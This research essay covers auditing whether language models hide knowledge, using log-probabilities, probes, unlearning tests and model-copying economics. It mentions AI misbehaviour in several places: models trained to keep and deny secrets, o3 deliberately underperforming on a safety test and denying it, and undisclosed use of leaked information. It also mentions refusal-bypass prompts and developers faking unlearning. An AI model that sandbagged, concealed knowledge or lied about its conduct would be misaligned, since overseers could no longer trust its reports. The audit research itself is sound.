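Some of the missing answers ranked below uninformative tokens such as "unsure". More than half of Llama 3 8B's replies on DBPedia were uninformative, a category that includes "unsure", empty replies and repeated strings. Tao and colleagues removed the uninformative tokens from the top k, added the most likely remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue. On the popular DBPedia questions, this raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 11.2% to 23.0%, the largest gain, but Mistral 7B's only from 16.5% to 16.7%. The average gain across the nine models was 4.5 percentage points.

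So "unsure" did hide some correct answers, but far fewer than the Hits@k figures suggest. Llama 3 8B had the correct answer in its top five on 48.3% of the questions. It wrote that answer on 9.8% of them, and on 13.6% once "unsure" was filtered out, which closes only a tenth of the gap. In most of the other cases, the model presumably ranked a wrong answer higher. Some of the recovered answers were probably lucky, because a model that can't reply "unsure" has to guess. Tao and colleagues report how many correct answers their filter added but not how many wrong ones.

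### What guessing would achieve

A model can rank the right token in its top five without knowing the fact, because it can rule out almost the entire vocabulary from the kind of answer the question needs. If the question asks for the capital of an American state, the model only has to recognise that the answer is one of the 50 state capitals. If it ranks those 50 in random order ahead of everything else, the correct one will be in the top five 10% of the time and in the top 50 every time. By comparison, a random ordering of Llama 3's whole vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens, would put the right token in the top five 0.004% of the time.

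A guesser that orders m plausible answers at random scores a hit with probability k/m, as long as k is no larger than m. Suppose a model knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses like this on the rest. Then

Hits@k = K + (1 − K) × k/m

and therefore

K = (Hits@k − k/m) / (1 − k/m)

Llama 3 8B's Hits@5 of 48.3% would mean that it knew 43% of the answers if each question had 50 plausible ones, 31% if each had 20, and none if each had 10. Tao and colleagues give no chance baseline, so it is hard to tell which estimate is closest.

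*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) treats guessing on multiple-choice tests the same way. On a four-option test, a model that scores 50% knows a third of the answers, and a third of its correct answers are lucky guesses. The paper points out that no signal computed from the model's own output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. An auditor can therefore correct the total score for guessing but can't tell which correct answers were lucky.

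Models often split a name into several tokens, so Tao and colleagues count a token as a match if it shares at least three consecutive characters with the correct answer. This makes accidental matches more likely. For example, "the" would match "Netherlands". With 100 tokens to compare against a long name or title, an accidental match wouldn't be surprising.

Some of Tao and colleagues' results look more like a flaw in the measure than a fact about memory. On questions about popular books, Llama 3 8B has a Hits@100 of 67.8%, while the much larger Llama 3 70B has only 44.2%. They conclude that bigger models don't necessarily have richer memories, but it would be strange for the bigger model to know so much less. They also found that Llama 3 8B's Hits@100 on DBPedia fell only from 90.5% on popular subjects to 87.1% on obscure ones, while its accuracy fell from 9.8% to 5.1%. They take this as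 a sign that models retain obscure facts without expressing them, but accidental hits would produce much the same pattern, since they don't require the model to have learned the fact.

Tao and colleagues defend Hits@k by noting that the gap appears in every domain and that the measure ranks models differently from accuracy. Both observations could also be true of a measure inflated by guessing. A measure with a fixed chance level would be easier to interpret. For example, *Inside-Out* (Ben David, Ofek and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a question as the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. A random ordering scores 50% however many candidates there are.

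### Words the model favours whatever the question

Models favour common words when they guess. In *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how badly this can distort a top-10 criterion, using GPT2-XL, an early model with about 1.6 billion parameters. For 14 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace, they found the answers the model favoured when the prompt named no subject. They then created false facts by replacing the correct answers with these favourites.

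When a fact counted as known if its answer appeared in the top 10, 64% of the false facts passed, but only about 17% of the true ones did. Counting only the top answer reduced the share of false facts that passed to 3.8%, but true facts passed no more often than false ones. The test was deliberately hard, and a modern model would probably do better, but it shows that a common word can rank highly for reasons unrelated to the question.

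Dong and colleagues propose to measure how much the question raises the answer's probability. With s for the subject, r for the relation (such as occupation) and o for the answer, their score is

KaRR = √( P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) )

The first ratio divides the answer's probability after the full question by its average probability after prompts about other facts on the same subject. The second divides it by the answer's average probability when the same question is about other subjects. Suppose a model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.2 as Shakespeare's occupation, 0.005 on average in other statements about Shakespeare, and 0.002 on average as other people's occupation. The ratios are 40 and 100, and the score is about 63, well above the threshold of 22 that Dong and colleagues use to decide that a model knows a fact.

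They also had people judge what GPT2-XL knew about 410 facts, based on its replies to several differently worded prompts. The score's rank correlation with these judgements was 0.43, compared with 0.08 for the top-10 criterion. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.)

Even this score can be high when the model is making a good guess. Dong and colleagues give the example of a model that names French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais only because his name sounds French. "French" would be more likely for him than for most people, and more likely as a native language than in other statements about him, so both ratios would be high. To catch this, the auditor could ask about an invented person with an equally French name. If "French" ranks just as highly, the name explains the result.

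### Controls for a model that refuses

If the model refuses a question about one subject but answers it about another, the refusal alone will make the answer's probability differ between the two. As in the baking example, the auditor can avoid this problem by first comparing answers within each question, then comparing the results across questions.

Suppose a model refuses to name Australia's capital but will name New Zealand's.

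| Question about | Log-probability of Canberra | Log-probability of Wellington | Canberra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (refused) | −4.0 | −6.0 | 2.0 |
| New Zealand (answered) | −3.5 | −0.5 | −3.0 |

Canberra's log-probability lead over Wellington is 5 higher on the Australian question than on the New Zealand one, so the odds of Canberra against Wellington are about 148 times as high there, even though Canberra's own log-probability is lower (−4.0 against −3.5). If the lead came only from Canberra being a more familiar word, it would be the same in both rows.

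This comparison shows that the subject matters, but the model might associate Australia with Canberra without knowing that it is the capital. The auditor should therefore include wrong answers that are at least as familiar as Canberra and just as closely tied to Australia, such as Sydney and Melbourne. Asking the model for "a city in Australia" would give a rough measure of how familiar each name is.

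Paraphrases test whether the result depends on the wording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) asked each question in 30 variants and counted the knowledge as accessible if at least one produced a correct answer. Labels based on about ten variants agreed well with those based on all 30. Accepting a single success makes sense for dangerous knowledge, since a malicious user needs only one wording that works. But a model that picked at random from 50 answers would have a 45% chance of being right at least once in 30 independent tries. Paraphrases of the same question aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the auditor still needs a baseline for guessing.

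The best baseline is a model known to lack the knowledge. Peleg and colleagues considered training one from scratch too expensive, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did so in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each run took about five days on 128 high-end processors, so the method is practical for a model of that size but not for a leading commercial one.

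Their model with the strictest filtering scored 39.9% on WMDP's four-option biology questions, compared with 52.8% for the same design trained on unfiltered data. An auditor who expected a model without the knowledge to score 25%, the usual chance level, would have wrongly credited the filtered model with a good deal of hazardous knowledge.

Much of the excess comes from clues in the answer options. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when O'Brien and colleagues showed them only the options, without the questions. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. On the other 868, the filtered model's score fell to 34.7% and the unfiltered model's to 43.2%. General biology knowledge may account for part of the remaining excess, and the filter may have missed some relevant documents.

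A developer can make an even closer comparison, with the same model just before its refusal training. If the correct answer had the same share of the probability among the candidates before and after, and the earlier model wrote it out, then the training hid the answer without removing it. Outsiders can approximate this comparison for open models with a published base version, though base and chat versions differ in more than their refusals.

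### Letters and recognition

Multiple-choice letters are another source of error, because a model may tend to choose a particular letter regardless of which answer it stands for. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT models, Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to choose the first of four options most often. A question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) instead chose D 22 times in 50, but a single ordering of the options can't show whether it favoured the letter D or the last position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D, but this didn't separate the effect of the letter from that of the position either.

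An auditor with log-probabilities can remove most of this bias without knowing its cause. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes rotating the options so that each appears once under each letter, then adding up each option's log-probabilities over the four rotations. If the model always adds 1.5 to the logit of D, every option gets that increase once, so the order of the totals doesn't change. The method takes four times as many queries, and it doesn't remove a preference that varies with the content of the options.

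Repeated questioning is another way to rule out random guesses. On questions with five options, *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the chance of guessing right ten times out of ten at one in ten million. But repetition doesn't rule out answers based on a clue in the options, because the clue is there every time. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested a small Gemma model on WMDP's biology questions with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model got 172 questions right in every order, and 39 of those even with the question removed. Reordering doesn't remove clues such as an option's length, and the longest option was correct in 42% of the dataset's questions.

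Even without clues, recognising an answer is easier than producing it, because the options supply information the model would otherwise have to come up with. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show how much this can affect a result in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They optimised a string to place before a question, meant to bring back knowledge that unlearning had removed. With this string, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer.

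Some of the difference may come from the string itself. Feng and colleagues estimate that a string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than is needed to encode the correct letters for 55% of the test. An optimised prompt might therefore be giving the model the answers. An auditor who reads log-probabilities from an ordinary prompt avoids this problem.

*Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) compared recognition and production on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study asked 13 models about each fact in both directions, for example who wrote a book and which book that person wrote. Questions that reversed the order in which the fact appeared on Wikipedia were harder when the model had to write the answer, but no harder, and often easier, in multiple choice. A high multiple-choice score is therefore good evidence that the knowledge isn't absent,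 but it doesn't show that a user could get the model to state it.

Auditors can reduce the help a model gets from seeing the answer options by scoring each candidate answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues did this for WMDP by leaving the options out of the prompt and comparing the four answers' length-adjusted log-probabilities. They had to drop 197 questions that made no sense without their options. This test is stricter than asking the model to choose a letter, but the auditor still supplies the correct words, so it doesn't show that the model can produce the answer itself.

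### Withheld, unsure or unable to recall

Even if the correct answer passes all these tests, something other than training to keep it back might explain why the model doesn't give it. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides refusals into two broad classes, those in which the model can't answer, perhaps for lack of information, and those in which it shouldn't.

Honest uncertainty can look much like suppression in a ranked list. Suppose a model gives "unsure" a probability of 60%, Olympia 6%, and eight other cities equal shares of the remaining 34%. Olympia ranks second, as the correct answer did in the baking example. But it has only 15% of the probability that the model gives to actual answers, so "unsure" is a fair answer. In the baking example, the correct letter had 80% of that probability.

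A refusal's probability is weak evidence of its cause. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that refusals were fluent, high-confidence text even when the model was declining for lack of knowledge. A low probability on the answer letters is also ambiguous. In one of the models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the combined probability of the four letters fell from 0.857 to 0.123 after further training on chemistry texts. The model had become more likely to open with ordinary prose rather than to refuse.

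The wording of a refusal is somewhat more informative. Son and colleagues found that in the last layers of one model, the signal for ignorance-based refusals favoured words such as "presently", while the signal for safety-based refusals favoured "illegal" and "privacy". An auditor could look for such words in a refusal and among the alternatives to its later tokens, although Son and colleagues leave output-only methods to future work. This check would fail if the developer had trained the model to claim ignorance, as with the rejection-trained models that Gu and colleagues studied.

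A more reliable test is to remove the refusal and see what the model answers. Kazei did this by shifting Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state away from refusing. The model then usually answered wrongly, so it had mostly been refusing questions it couldn't answer. In the forced-letter study, by contrast, Llama chose the correct letter for many of the questions it had refused. A refusal can therefore begin with the same words whether or not the model knows the answer.

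Kazei's results also suggest that a model can refuse for superficial reasons. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. On obscure questions about earlier events, Qwen was wrong two thirds of the time and never refused.

In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a test that needs only the model's text. They first let the model answer or decline each question, then repeat the declined questions with an instruction to answer them all. They use both rounds to estimate the rank correlation between the model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. A high correlation means that the model tends to refuse the questions it would get wrong. The test suits factual questions, but a model trained to refuse on safety grounds may refuse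 again in the second round.

Finally, a model can hold a fact and be unable to retrieve it. Calderon and Yona count a fact as encoded if the model can complete it in a context like the one in which it would have appeared during training. By this standard, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% when asked directly. This knowledge is suppressed in the sense that the model holds it but doesn't state it, though nobody trained the model to hide it. In models designed for reasoning, reasoning first recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts the model had missed, compared with 5% to 15% of those it hadn't encoded. If an answer appears once the model reasons, the auditor should consider poor recall before concluding that the model was withholding it.

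### What an auditor may conclude

These patterns run from the weakest evidence of suppressed knowledge to the strongest.

1. The correct answer ranks low, or scores across a test are no better than an ignorant model's. The auditor has found no sign of the knowledge but can't call it absent, since a model may hold knowledge that doesn't reach its output scores.
2. The correct answer appears in the top 5 or 20 on one question, and the auditor has made no comparisons. The model has probably recognised what kind of answer the question calls for.
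3. The correct answer has most of the probability among equally familiar alternatives, but only on one question. The model leans towards it, though a lucky guess could look the same.
4. Over a few hundred questions with rotated options, the model clearly outscores both a model known to lack the knowledge and its own score with the questions hidden. It has some knowledge of the subject, at least enough to recognise answers, but the auditor can't say which ones it knows.
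5. The lead of one particular answer disappears when the auditor changes the subject, and holds up across about ten paraphrases and against familiar wrong answers. The auditor may reasonably say that the model knows this fact, but not why it doesn't state it.
6. The model passes the tests for a particular fact and refuses the question, but wrote the correct answer before its refusal training. The auditor may call this suppressed knowledge and attribute the silence to the training.

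## Can a model know an answer that its log-probabilities do not show?

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a model doesn't know the right answer because it ranks far down the list. Log-probabilities describe what a model is likely to write next, and a model can know a fact without being likely to write it. Training can lower an answer's score while leaving most of what produced the answer intact.

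### Answers that score low in the output but high inside

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and had another model grade them for correctness. If the reference answer wasn't among the samples, they added it. They then compared four kinds of score by the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which each gave the correct answer the higher score.

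Three of the scores use only output probabilities: the probability of the whole answer, a version adjusted for length, and P(True). To get P(True), the researchers show the model a question with a candidate answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of the token "True". The fourth score is internal and comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's hidden state whether an answer is correct.

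One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows three of the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
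| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

An auditor who looked only at answer probabilities would conclude that the model had confused the bus with the engine, but the probe ranks both correct answers first.

Across all the questions, the probe's share of correctly ranked pairs was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, in relative terms (as a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would be). The difference was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, it was 12.5%.

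P(True) was the best output-based score in every setting, so the gap is wider for auditors who rely on the probability of the answer itself. P(True) needs the log-probability of only one output token, which an auditor can often get from an ordinary top-k list. It is worth trying before concluding that a model lacks the knowledge, although a model trained to deny what it knows might also give the correct answer a low P(True).

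For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe scored it above every incorrect candidate. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so many of these answers were probably less likely than that. Nobody had trained the models to conceal who wrote a book, so this is a failure of recall and not a refusal, but an auditor who saw only the output couldn't tell it from ignorance.

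### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_h x_h + b

Here x is the hidden state at a chosen layer, and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to examples with known labels. The final matrix produces logits in much the same way, so a probe is in effect an extra row for a property the researcher chooses, such as "this answer is correct". A probe can also use hidden states from earlier layers, which are not direct inputs to the final matrix.

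An auditor with complete logits could train a linear probe on them and lose nothing compared with probing the last layer's hidden state, because that hidden state can be calculated from the logits. In the two-dimensional toy model, the first number in the hidden state is Sydney's logit, and the second is half the difference between the logits of "Sorry" and Sydney. For prompt 1, this correctly gives 1 and (5 − 1)/2 = 2. A list of 20 log-probabilities is far too short to recover the hidden state of a model with thousands of dimensions, and even complete logits don't give the auditor the middle layers.

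Because a probe is trained, it might learn facts from its training examples and then appear to find them in the model. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the people, products and answers in the training questions out of the test questions. Their probe also can't have succeeded just by favouring likely answers. It could have learned to do so, since the correct examples in its training were mostly the model's own top answers, but it would then have ranked answers the model never sampled near the bottom.

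A probe can also work by detecting something related to its target. For example, when a probe predicts a country's life expectancy, the hidden state may contain only the country's wealth, and the probe may have learned how the two are related. If a probe fails, the model may still hold the information in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

### Information behind refusals

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, used probes to predict answers that models refuse to give. They first asked three open chat models for figures such as the rate of substance abuse in an occupation, using prompts designed to bypass refusals. They then gave the models a harmless sentence that only named the occupation, and trained probes to predict the earlier answers from the models' hidden states. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the predictions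 and the earlier answers was around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. The two smaller models gave weaker results.

These correlations measure agreement with what the model said in response to bypass prompts, and many of the questions have no reliable true answer. The hidden state might contain only facts about the occupation from which a probe can predict the refused figure, rather than the figure itself. Shrivastava and Holtzman also report the result from whichever layer did best on the test data, which tends to overstate the probe's performance. The correlations usually rose when they trained on hidden states from the bypass prompts, and they acknowledge that the models may have partly made up answers in response to those prompts.

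Two further results make a stronger case that refusal training left the information in place. Some probes trained on a base model, which had never learned to refuse, also predicted the chat version's answers. For some attributes, the probe's values also agreed with the chat model's choices of which of two occupations ranked higher. This agreement suggests that the model uses the information rather than just storing it, though the researchers again had to bypass refusals to get the comparisons.

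Refusals can hide prejudices as well as facts. In *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked ten open models which of ten social groups best fitted a description, such as a strong job candidate. Llama 2 7B gave a usable answer to only 20% of the questions. A fairness test that treats refusals as neutral would have counted the rest as fair. When the researchers altered the models' internal activations to reduce refusals, Llama 2 7B answered every question, and all ten models showed statistically significant preferences. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, picked "liberal" as the admitted student 46% of the time, compared with the 10% that equal treatment would imply.

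Two findings by Himelstein and colleagues suggest that the intervention did not create these preferences. It barely changed the model's scores on an existing bias test, and different versions of it gave similar results. By contrast, two runs of a prompt-based attack produced clearly different biases. The researchers didn't check whether log-probabilities would have shown the same preferences when the model refused to answer, as log-probabilities did for the gas in the baking example. So their study shows that a model's text can hide a bias, but not that log-probabilities would miss it.

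### How auditors fared with secret-keeping models

An auditor who can see inside a model does not always do better than one who can't. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three families of models trained to use a secret but deny having it. One family adapted its advice to the user's gender while claiming not to know it. A smaller model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret, using either tools that examined the tested model's internals or methods that used only its inputs and outputs.

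The auditor usually did better with internal tools than by reading the conversation alone, but the best output-only methods worked better still. In two of the three settings, they led the auditor to the secret more than 90% of the time. In the third, nearly every method worked poorly when the auditor asked about the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its hidden states may hold no trace of it at that moment. Similarly, in an audit for dangerous knowledge, a model might recognise a forbidden topic and decline before computing anything specific to the answer, in which case neither the log-probabilities nor a probe would reveal the answer.

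The comparison didn't include log-probabilities, and some of the output-only methods need controls that ordinary customers may not have. The secrets were simple, and each came from a single round of fine-tuning, so different tools could work better on real concealed knowledge.

### Lowering a score without removing the knowledge

In the Canberra example, refusal training left Canberra's logit 2 above Sydney's, so comparing right and wrong answers still worked. Suppose the developer instead subtracts 10 from Canberra's logit. The logit falls from 3 to −7, and Canberra's log-probability becomes −12.0. Canberra now ranks below even Perth, so the comparison fails too. But the hidden state doesn't change, and adding the 10 back restores the answer.

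In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) tried this subtraction on small models that had learned made-up facts. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every test that involved only running it. They conclude that such tests can't certify removal when a developer might be trying to cheat.

Ordinary unlearning can have a similar effect by accident. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning changed how strongly the final layers used stored information but not the information itself. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes the theoretical point that suppressing an output depends on the part of the model that turns hidden states into tokens, while erasing knowledge depends on the layers that produce those states. Training that rewards only a low score on the answer creates no particular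 pressure to change those layers.

The training may also affect only the wordings it used. Yang and Yeung tested unlearned models with paraphrases not used in training. Of the models produced by methods that work on the answer's score, between 77% and 87% still showed knowledge of the facts. Among models that looked adequate on the trained wordings, the average log-probability of the forgotten facts in new wordings was 2.82 higher than in a model that had never learned them. An auditor should therefore include questions that the developer couldn't have trained on.

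### Scores that are too low

A model that never learned a fact should not give the right answer an especially low probability. Kaleem (2026) used this to look for suppression in *Compared to What?*. He trained two small models on the birthplaces of invented people, each born in one of 12 cities, and then made them unlearn some of the people. For comparison, he trained versions that had never seen those people, and versions in which he froze the lower layers during unlearning to ensure the knowledge remained there.

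The never-taught version of Qwen3-0.6B gave the right city an average log-probability of −11.4, while the versions with frozen layers gave it about −70. Two standard unlearning methods also pushed the city's log-probability below the never-taught level. RMU, which scrambles internal representations, put it about 8 lower, and NPO, which trains a model to disfavour its original answers, put it 23 to 46 lower.

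Part of NPO's drop was general damage, because it also lowered the right city's log-probability by 10 to 15 for people no version had been taught about. The rest was specific to the people the model was trained to forget. Comparing the right city with wrong ones for the same person would have shown whether training had pushed down that answer in particular or cities in general.

Kaleem cites the 2.82 figure from Yang and Yeung as the same phenomenon, but it shows the opposite, since their models assigned the forgotten facts a higher probability than a never-taught model did. A separate result from Yang and Yeung does agree with Kaleem's. Gradient ascent and NPO often made forgotten answers far less likely than they were under the never-taught model. Such low probabilities suggest that training has suppressed the knowledge, whereas probabilities above the never-taught level suggest that it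 remains.

Either way, the auditor needs to know what log-probability a model that was never taught the answer would give it. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and that a low answer probability doesn't establish unlearning without a retrained model for comparison. Outsiders rarely have such a model. They also need a server that returns log-probabilities for answers they supply, because a token with a log-probability of −70 will never appear in a top-20 list.

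### Testing recovery by retraining

Another approach is to retrain the model briefly and see how quickly the knowledge returns. Kaleem fine-tuned each version on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half. The table compares three tests on Qwen3-0.6B. A value of 0.5 means the test couldn't distinguish the model from one that was never taught the information, and values near 0 or 1 mean it nearly always could.

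| Model | Answer's log-probability | Probe at the last layer | Recovery after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lower layers | 0.10–0.17 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.65–0.80 |
| NPO | 0.10–0.17 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.58–0.61 |
| RMU | 0.10–0.17 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The probe detected the knowledge in the frozen layers but did not detect it in the RMU model, which then recovered its facts easily. An auditor who relied on probes would have declared the RMU model's knowledge gone. The evidence on NPO is weaker than Kaleem suggests, because 0.58 is close to 0.5 and he ran the retraining on only one never-taught model. Since all these figures come from 48 forgotten people and models of under a billion parameters, they are best taken as a guide to which tests can disagree.

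Feng and colleagues describe a more striking recovery, reported in earlier research. An RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions. After fine-tuning on five examples from outside the material it was trained to forget, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples can't teach the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the model.

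Recovery after retraining on the forgotten material itself is much weaker evidence, because that material would also teach a model that had never seen it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used one method that cut a model's accuracy on forgotten text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and fine-tuning on the same text brought it back to about 77%. To separate recovery from new learning, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compare each unlearned model with one that was never taught the material and is given the same retraining. Many of the unlearned models recovered faster than the never-taught models learned.

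Even training on unrelated questions can help a model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues took a model released before a benchmark about fictional authors existed and fine-tuned it on some of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy rose on held-out questions whose answers it couldn't have known, presumably because the questions shared patterns. In their tests, retraining also restored much more accuracy when they compared the probabilities of answer letters than when they compared the probabilities of the answers' text, especially for NPO.

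Lee and colleagues propose a test that avoids retraining. They copy hidden states at one layer of the unlearned model into the original model and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. If states from a model that was never taught the answer lower it by 2, and states from the unlearned model lower it by 0.5, they count a quarter of the knowledge at that layer as erased.

The researchers compared this test with 19 others, first on 60 models that either had or hadn't learned the facts. When they paired a model that had learned the facts with one that hadn't, the answer's probability was higher in the first model 82% of the time. A measure that compares right answers with wrong ones was higher in that model 95% of the time, and a measure based on copying hidden states 97% of the time. None of these 60 models had been through unlearning. When the researchers retrained unlearned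 models, the measure comparing right and wrong answers changed very differently than it did in a model that was never taught the facts, so its good result on ordinary models may not carry over to suppressed knowledge.

An API customer can't copy hidden states and may not be able to fine-tune the model. Vetted evaluators might be able to fine-tune it, since Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning at the same access level as log-probabilities.

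### When the decision comes before the answer

A language model's probabilities always depend on the text before them. *Leak@k* (2025) gives an example in which an unlearned model was unlikely to begin a sensitive answer, but once sampling had produced its first token, the next ones became much more likely. In a reasoning model, hundreds or thousands of tokens can come before the visible answer. The overall probability of an answer is

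P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

where the sum covers every piece of reasoning that the model might write. A log-probability for the final answer gives only the last factor, for the one piece of reasoning that the model did write.

Suppose a reasoning model is asked the baking question. In 90% of runs, its reasoning ends with a decision to answer A, and B then has a probability of 0.001. In the other 10%, it works through the chemistry, and B has a probability of 0.98. Averaged over all runs, B's probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.98, or about 0.099, but the auditor sees 0.001 in nine runs out of ten.

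Dividing by the total probability of the four letters helped with the refusal, but it doesn't help here, because reasoning that settles on A raises only A's probability. The model may have identified the right gas several paragraphs earlier.

An auditor could repeat the question and average the results. If one run in ten reveals the answer, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Turning reasoning off, where the provider allows it, takes less compute. But Calderon and Yona found that reasoning helps models recall facts they miss when asked directly, so turning it off can also hide knowledge.

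The auditor could also read the reasoning for signs of a decision to withhold. Cywiński and colleagues cite a real case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety test and then denied it. They also cite research in which models exploited leaked information without disclosing it, so reasoning that looks innocent doesn't rule out a decision to withhold. Customers of the large providers usually see only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out any sign of such a decision.

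## How much does a copier gain from log-probabilities?

Somebody who wants to copy a model could use its log-probabilities to learn facts about the model, train an imitation, or recover text from its training data. An imitation is the most valuable of these, and large AI companies complain about it. But the copying campaigns they describe collected the models' text output, and the best-documented ones targeted a company that has never returned log-probabilities.

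### Learning a model's precision

Carlini and colleagues could recover a model's final layer only from APIs that accepted a logit bias. Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed just one ordinary reply with 20 log-probabilities to infer the numerical format in which a model computes its logits, a detail that providers rarely disclose (*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, ICLR 2026).

A low-precision format can hold only certain values. Suppose a format holds only multiples of 0.25, and a model with a three-token vocabulary produces the logits 2.5, 1.75 and 0.25. The shared number that separates logits from log-probabilities is 2.956, so the API returns −0.456, −1.206 and −2.706. Adding 2.956 to all three turns them back into multiples of 0.25. The outsider doesn't know the shared number, so they have to search for one that turns every log-probability into a value the format can hold. With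 20 log-probabilities, a format coarser than the true one will rarely fit by accident.

Real formats have uneven gaps between values, but the search is still easy. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent at most 65,536 values. The logit behind the first log-probability must be one of them, so a copier has at most that many candidates to check against the other 19 log-probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. This finding covers only the logits, and a model's earlier layers can use other formats. A competitor could do very little with the information. A customer might care more, because a provider can save money by quietly moving a model to lower precision, which may make the model worse.

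### What a student learns from one token

The model that a copier imitates through distillation is the teacher, and the copier's own model is the student. If the copier has only text, each position in a reply shows the one token that the teacher happened to write. Training then tries to reduce the loss

L_text = −log q(y)

where y is that token and q(y) is the probability the student gives it. If the copier also has log-probabilities, training can use the teacher's probability pᵢ for every listed token:

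L_dist = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + … )

Suppose the teacher completes "The car was" and gives "red" a probability of 0.6, "blue" 0.3 and "green" 0.1. The student gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The last four columns of the table show how one training step changes the student's logits, before scaling by the step size. Each change is the target probability minus the student's probability.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from log-probabilities | Push if the teacher writes "red" | Push if it writes "blue" | Push if it writes "green" |
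|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| blue | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| green | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 |

The student should raise its probability for "red" and lower the other two. With log-probabilities, every training step does this. With text, four replies in ten push "red" down, because the teacher wrote something else. L_dist is always 1.294, while L_text is 1.609, 0.693 or 1.204 depending on the token, and averages 1.294. Text therefore gives the same training signal on average, but with a lot of noise. Estimating the teacher's 0.6 probability for "red" from samples with a standard error of 0.05 would take 96 replies.

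Log-probabilities also let the copier soften the teacher's distribution, so that the student learns more from the less likely tokens. To do this, the copier divides the scores by a temperature above 1 before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. *Caliber* (2026), a paper on protecting APIs that return scores, assumes an attacker with an ordinary subscription who uses this method.

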